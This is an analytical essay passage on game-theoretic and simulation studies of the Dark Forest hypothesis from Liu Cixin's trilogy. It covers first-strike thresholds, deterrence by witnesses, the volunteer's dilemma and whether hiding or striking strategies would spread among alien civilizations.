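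In the most relevant experiments, a strong civilization believed that a weak one might overtake it. When attacking carried no penalty, the strong one always attacked, at both levels of reasoning. When attacking carried a penalty of 0.1, a first-level civilization attacked more often the surer it was of being overtaken. A second-level civilization never attacked, because it understood that its rival would gain nothing by attacking, even after overtaking it.

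Kuusela and Roy then kept the cost of attacking at 0.1 but had each side assume a 50% chance that the other could attack without cost. The strong civilization now attacked in 14% to 23% of cases in the four settings where it was surest of being overtaken, and in 6% or fewer in the others. The margin of error for a single setting is almost 25 percentage points, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the rise in all four is less likely to be chance. The same uncertainty made the weak civilization hide in 31% to 50% of cases, although it had almost never hidden when it knew the other's values.

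The title therefore overstates how much higher-order reasoning is to blame. Moving from the first level of reasoning to the second stopped the harmful attacks, and doubt about the other side's values brought some of them back.

These results also fit Ou's threshold fairly well. Since an attack on a weaker civilization cannot fail, q is 1 and the threshold is K/M. The threshold is zero when attacking carries no penalty, so any fear justifies a strike, and 0.1 when the penalty is a tenth of the loss from being destroyed. With even odds that a rival is selfish and near certainty of being overtaken, r is well above 0.1. The threshold would therefore predict more attacks than the simulation produced, but it doesn't account for the fact that these civilizations give less weight to later dangers and must estimate them from random samples.

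Kwan Hong Tan's *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian game* (September 2026) also deals with only two civilizations. According to Dam, the civilization that receives a signal strikes first only above a threshold that depends on both sides' circumstances. Tan calls an effective first strike "a necessary strategic component" of the Dark Forest, which agrees with the importance of q in Ou's model.

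Smith objects that universal striking doesn't seem to be a robust equilibrium. As he suggests, mutual attack is a more fragile equilibrium than restraint when strikes usually fail, but the reverse is true when they usually succeed.

### Signals, defences and other values

A civilization might prove its goodwill by making a sacrifice. Ou suggests irreversible disarmament, gifts or the disclosure of technology. Such a signal distinguishes peaceful civilizations from hostile ones only if a peaceful sender loses no more than it gains from the other side's trust, while a hostile sender loses at least as much as it gains.

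Even if a signal proves that neither side is hostile, so that π is zero, attacking is still risk-dominant when q is above 0.5, because each side may fear that the other will attack out of fear. The signal has to show that its sender won't or can't strike. Irreversible disarmament does this, as does the black domain in *Death's End*, but a generous gift doesn't, because the sender keeps its weapons. Disarming is dangerous, though, unless the other side also disarms or is already known to be peaceful.

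Defence works without trust, and it doesn't have to be perfect. With π at 0.1, restraint becomes the safer choice once defence brings q below 0.45. A civilization spread over many hidden settlements might manage this even if it could not save any particular settlement. But both sides have to know about the defences, because a secret shelter does nothing to discourage an attack, even if it saves lives afterwards.

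K can also include other values, such as the moral harm of striking and the value of anything lost with the victim. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* proposes that civilizations seek information as well as their own survival, and a destroyed neighbour can no longer provide any. With π at 0.1 and q at 0.7, restraint becomes risk-dominant once K is more than 17.5% of M. That is a large loss, but the survival axiom allows it, because the axiom requires only that extinction be worse than any combination of other losses.

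We don't know how aliens weigh such losses. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* argues that we probably can't predict what would be rational for them without knowing their appetite for risk. A civilization willing to take risks might trust its neighbour even when attacking is risk-dominant. The paper also argues, as McTier does, that an alien civilization would probably not act as one. A divided civilization might be unable to promise restraint on behalf of all its members.

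### Singer's position

Singer's situation differs from this game because he has found a much weaker civilization that has not found him. It cannot strike at a position it doesn't know, and it cannot fear Singer in particular, so neither the chain of suspicion nor risk dominance gives him a reason to shoot. His remaining reason is that the civilization may grow, find his people and attack them later.

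Let d be the chance that Singer's people eventually die if he leaves the neighbour alone, and f the chance that they die if he strikes. Striking is better exactly when

(d − f)M > K.

K is small, since Singer's superior hands over a foil without much discussion. M now matters as much as it did for hiding, because a strike on a helpless target is almost safe. If d is one in a million and f is one in ten million, striking is worthwhile when M exceeds about 1.1 million times K. This may be why the strong often attack the weak in Ou's simulations.

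But a large M favors striking only if a strike lowers the risk to Singer's people. He could keep watching and strike later, which reduces the benefit of acting now, although his information will always be out of date. A failed strike would also tell the survivors that someone is out there. If there were even a two-in-a-million chance that an unseen witness would trace the foil back to him and destroy his people, f would exceed d. In that case, the more Singer feared extinction, the more reason he would have to leave the Solar System alone.

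## Many civilizations: witnesses, and whether the two behaviours spread

An attacker can never be sure that it has found every civilization, so it can't rule out a witness, a third civilization that observes the strike and may respond to it. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to this danger. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify the right targets, hit them and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no witness able and willing to strike the attacker. If each of the four conditions has a probability of 0.95, the chance of a counterattack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 0.9 it is 34%. Korhonen notes that strategists have counted the ability to destroy ten cities as a credible deterrent, and suggests that a threatened loss of 1% to 10% of a civilization might be enough to deter an attack.

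The formula assumes that every failure leads to punishment, although survivors may be unable or unwilling to fight. It also leaves out the danger of not attacking. A risk of 18.5% deters an attacker that would otherwise be fairly safe, but it won't deter one that expects to die anyway.

An attacker faces a problem whether civilizations are far apart or close together. Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. A weapon would then arrive at least 400 years after the light that revealed the target left it, and the victim might have settled other worlds by then. If civilizations are closer together, the victim has less time to spread, but there are more witnesses to the attack.

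Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies and parent worlds. They have good reason to fear a neighbour that exterminates others. Singer's people are already at war with a "fringe world", apparently of their own kind. A weak civilization that makes no effort to hide could also be a decoy set up by a stronger one to draw out attackers, so Earth's carelessness should perhaps have made Singer more cautious.

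An attacker may be discovered even if nobody sees the attack. Kent points out that when a conspicuous species falls silent, observers elsewhere may guess that another species has taken over its home, and may search the area for the conqueror's other habitats. The conqueror could make it look as if the victim had destroyed itself, but that would be hard to believe if several neighbours seemed to destroy themselves within a short time.

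The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that witnesses would act. A witness could expose itself by striking the attacker, so in a galaxy where everyone hides, most witnesses have good reason to do nothing. Singer, a witness himself, sees that someone has already struck Trisolaris, and he turns his attention to Earth rather than to the attacker. Korhonen replies that attacking a proven killer, which has shown some of what it can do, is a different kind of risk from attacking a stranger, but a frightened witness can also respond by hiding better.

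A large number of civilizations can make up for this reluctance. Suppose 1,000 unseen civilizations each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a strike and answering it. The chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou proves that striking becomes less attractive with every third party that might see it, and that a target with enough allies is not worth attacking whatever it intends. A crowded galaxy therefore weakens the case for the cleansing gene and strengthens the case for the hiding gene. Chao Yu reached a similar conclusion in 2015. As Dam quotes him, the safest course for a civilization that discovers another is to reduce its contact with the outside, rather than observe or eliminate the other civilization.

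Jebari and Asker argue that discovering a civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unobserved and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking. Humanity would then have less reason to strike first. The argument has some force, because older civilizations could presumably find anything that humans can, and they have had longer to destroy it.

But Jebari and Asker do not specify the mechanism, and a neighbour may have survived only because no hunter had noticed it yet. In the trilogy, Earth and Trisolaris are close neighbours in a galaxy full of hunters, and both survive until someone reveals their positions.

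### How much an unseen party matters

Dam asks how unlikely interference must be before a civilization can safely consider only its neighbour when making a decision. In Dam's main example, a civilization has found an aggressor that will attack it in every later step, and each attack has a 0.99 chance of destroying the civilization. The civilization can either strike or do nothing, and each strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying the aggressor. Even in peace, the civilization has only a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, and it wants to last as long as possible.

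If nobody else acts, the civilization can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of three steps (the present one and two later ones) if it strikes, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking therefore gains it 0.72 steps.

Now suppose that unseen parties might act. In the worst case for striking, they destroy the aggressor themselves, then protect the civilization if it held back and kill it if it struck. Holding back is then better by almost 0.9 steps. If w is the chance that an unseen party acts, striking is better under every belief about what that party would do only while

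0.72 × (1 − w) ≥ 0.9 × w,

which holds up to a w of about 0.445. The threshold depends on how far ahead the civilization looks and on whether unseen parties might help it.

| Later steps | Threshold if unseen parties may help | Threshold if they never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls so far over two hundred steps because other dangers limit what a civilization can gain by striking. Removing the aggressor adds only about 7.3 steps, while an ally that made the civilization almost immortal could add up to 179. The very low threshold therefore depends on the possibility of such an ally.

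Distance raises the threshold from 0.398 to 0.768 over six later steps if no unseen party can respond before the fifth. But Dam assumes that a civilization can never be certain it has detected everyone nearby.

Dam does not recommend any course of action. The threshold is also below one half for collaborating and for doing nothing, so an even chance of interference undermines any argument based on the neighbour alone, unless the civilization knows that every alternative would destroy it. Above the threshold, striking may still be right, depending on what the civilization believes about the unseen parties.

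Witnesses can even make striking safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A much stronger enemy then expects to find less at the striker's location and attacks someone else. On average, the striker is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

### Who bears the cost of a strike

Destroying a civilization that endangers everyone benefits everyone, but only the striker bears the loss. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) studies the games in Liu's novels, and Dam reports that one of these games is a volunteer's dilemma. Each player gains v if at least one player launches a strike, and each player who launches loses c. As the number of players grows, the chance that at least one launches approaches 1 − c/v.

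This follows from the equilibrium in which all players launch with the same probability. A player that launches gets v − c. If each of the N players waits with probability s, a player that waits gets v(1 − sᴺ⁻¹) on average, since it gains v unless all the others wait too. In equilibrium these payoffs are equal, so sᴺ⁻¹ = c/v. If c is a tenth of v and there are ten players, each launches with probability 23%, and the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 1,000 players, each launches with probability 0.23%, but the chance that at least one does is still 90%.

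An exposed world can be in great danger even if almost every civilization holds back, so its destruction would not show that the cleansing gene is common. Navarro and Pereau go slightly too far in concluding that "a world-killer will always emerge", since in this example there is a 10% chance that nobody launches.

The game also suggests that the cleansing gene should be rare, because selection should favour civilizations that leave the cleansing to others. Punishing an attacker raises the same problem, because the witness that does it takes a risk on behalf of the rest.

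### Whether civilizations can inherit a strategy

A gene can spread only if civilizations differ in the trait and pass it on. They probably differ in how much they hide and how readily they attack, but it is harder to show that they pass these traits on. A colony might keep the habits of the world that founded it, but civilizations that arise separately inherit nothing from one another. If all new civilizations arise separately, destroying the noisy ones cannot make later ones quieter.

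Liu's own simulation covered 350,000 civilizations and ran on a 286, a type of personal computer from the 1980s. Without its rules and detailed results, nobody can tell which behaviours spread in it or why, so it is part of the history of Liu's idea but not evidence for either gene.

Ou models selection mathematically, with strategies multiplying in proportion to their success. If hiding is the fitter strategy, it spreads however rare it is at first. Striking spreads only if enough civilizations already do it. If the base threat is 0.1, strikes succeed 70% of the time and attackers lose almost nothing by striking, the tipping point is 22% of the civilizations that are not already hostile. A new cleansing gene would start far below that and normally die out. Over a very long time, rare mutations can carry it past the tipping point, and the population then spends most of its time in the risk-dominant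 equilibrium, which at these values is mutual attack.

### Ou's simulation of inherited traits

The mathematical model assumes that when two civilizations meet, each has found the other. To see what happens when this often isn't true, Ou placed 100 civilizations at random on a map whose opposite edges join. Each civilization inherits one trait that determines whether it broadcasts and another that determines whether it strikes whatever it detects. Some are hostile and strike even without the second trait. Light and weapons take time to cross the map. If a strike fails, the target strikes back, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else.

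When a civilization dies, the offspring of a survivor takes its place. Survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be the parent, and traits mutate in 2% of births. Ou ran each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps.

In every run with 10% of civilizations hostile and strikes succeeding 70% of the time, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5%. Striking by non-hostile civilizations fell to at most 2%, although at these values it is risk-dominant between two civilizations that have found each other. Most victims had not found their attacker, so killing them rarely prevented an attack. Attackers lost more from failed strikes and exposure than they gained.

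Striking survived only when Ou made 30% of civilizations hostile, raised the success rate to 95% and made strikes invisible to others. Under those conditions, strikers made up between 15% and 85% of the non-hostile civilizations in eleven of the twelve runs, and a majority in four. When Ou switched off mutation, striking took over in one of four runs and disappeared in the other three. With no hostile civilizations and enough to gain from contact, most civilizations kept broadcasting.

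Some of the rules work against strikers. Strikers destroy possible contacts, which would have helped them leave offspring, and they have no special claim to the victim's place. The cleansing gene might do better in a model where the killer took that place.

### Ou's simulation of reasoning civilizations

In Ou's other simulation, civilizations inherit nothing. They arise at random in unoccupied territory, start small and grow on resources they share with overlapping neighbours. Larger ones are easier to find. Occasionally a civilization's capability jumps fivefold, as in a technological explosion. A strike is more likely to succeed when the attacker is stronger relative to its target. Newcomers believe that almost nobody strikes, but they learn from what happens to others. They use Ou's conditions to decide whether to hide or strike.

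In this simulation, non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times weaker, 60% of those two to five times weaker, 1% of their peers and none that were stronger. They struck a median of 36% of all the civilizations they found, though this figure varied greatly with the conditions.

| Change to the simulation | Median share of discoveries struck |
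|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| No hostile civilizations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in capability | 18% |
| Each strike has a 60% chance of exposing the attacker | 14% |
| Strikes cost 5% of the extinction loss, instead of 0.05% | 1% |

Singer is in the position of these strong civilizations, and simple calculation is enough to produce behaviour like his, even with no cleansing gene and no hostile neighbours. He considers the resources a foil uses but not the damage it does to space. If that damage amounted to 5% of the loss from his own people's extinction, a civilization making the same calculation under Ou's rules would almost never strike.

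These civilizations also learn to hide. Among those that survived 100 steps, a median of 10% still broadcast. When Ou stopped them from learning, all the survivors still broadcast. Only 13% of newcomers lasted that long, so most died before they had found anyone. Each quiet survivor had learned to hide by watching others die, though an observer might think it had inherited the habit.

When Ou made all civilizations equally capable and stopped them from growing, none struck first and 87% of newcomers survived 100 steps. Only 1% of the established ones broadcast, so hiding persisted even without first strikes by peaceful civilizations. Ou chose the settings and presents both simulations as illustrations, so they cannot show how common such conditions are in the real universe.

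Kwan Hong Tan's *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* (September 2026) describes another simulation, in which fear can spread between civilizations. According to Dam, civilizations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and nearby witnesses to an attack become more hostile. Attackers consider retaliation by the target but not by these witnesses. Tan concludes that the Dark Forest is "a conditional, endogenous phase rather than a universal equilibrium", meaning that it develops only under some conditions. Witnesses in this model can spread violence, whereas Korhonen expects them to deter it. But Tan wrote their reaction into the rules, so the model can't show that real witnesses would react this way.

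### Civilizations that expand instead of hiding

Selection favours lineages that multiply as well as those that survive. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) distinguishes quiet aliens from loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. The paper argues that loud aliens fill the universe early, leaving no room for later civilizations to arise. This would explain why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. It could also explain why we see no expanding civilization, since we could only have arisen where none had reached.

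Such a lineage could outgrow a hidden one. Suppose a hidden civilization keeps its only world safe forever, while each world in a loud lineage founds twenty colonies before it dies, and hunters destroy eighteen of them. After ten generations the loud lineage has 1,024 worlds and the hidden civilization still has one. The loud lineage no longer has much reason to hide, because no single strike can end it. It also has less need to hunt, because it occupies the places where rivals would have arisen.

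Neither of Ou's simulations tests this possibility. The simulation of inherited traits has a fixed population, and no one founds colonies in the simulation of reasoning civilizations. Hiding could still become common if hunters destroyed loud lineages while those lineages were confined to one or two systems, as Singer tries to do with humanity. Otherwise, hiding might protect each civilization that inherits it and still become rare.

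Hanson and colleagues argue that quiet civilizations must be rare too if loud ones develop from them. If there were many quiet civilizations nearby, some would probably have become loud by now, unless that change is very unlikely. Hunters could make it unlikely by destroying every civilization that began to expand.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread between the stars while leaving only weak traces. If so, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. A lineage of such machines could hide while multiplying, which would remove the main obstacle to an inherited habit of hiding. There is no evidence yet that one exists. The paper favours searches for alien artifacts and faint signs of technology, and cites a proposal to look for artifacts in images of the Moon.
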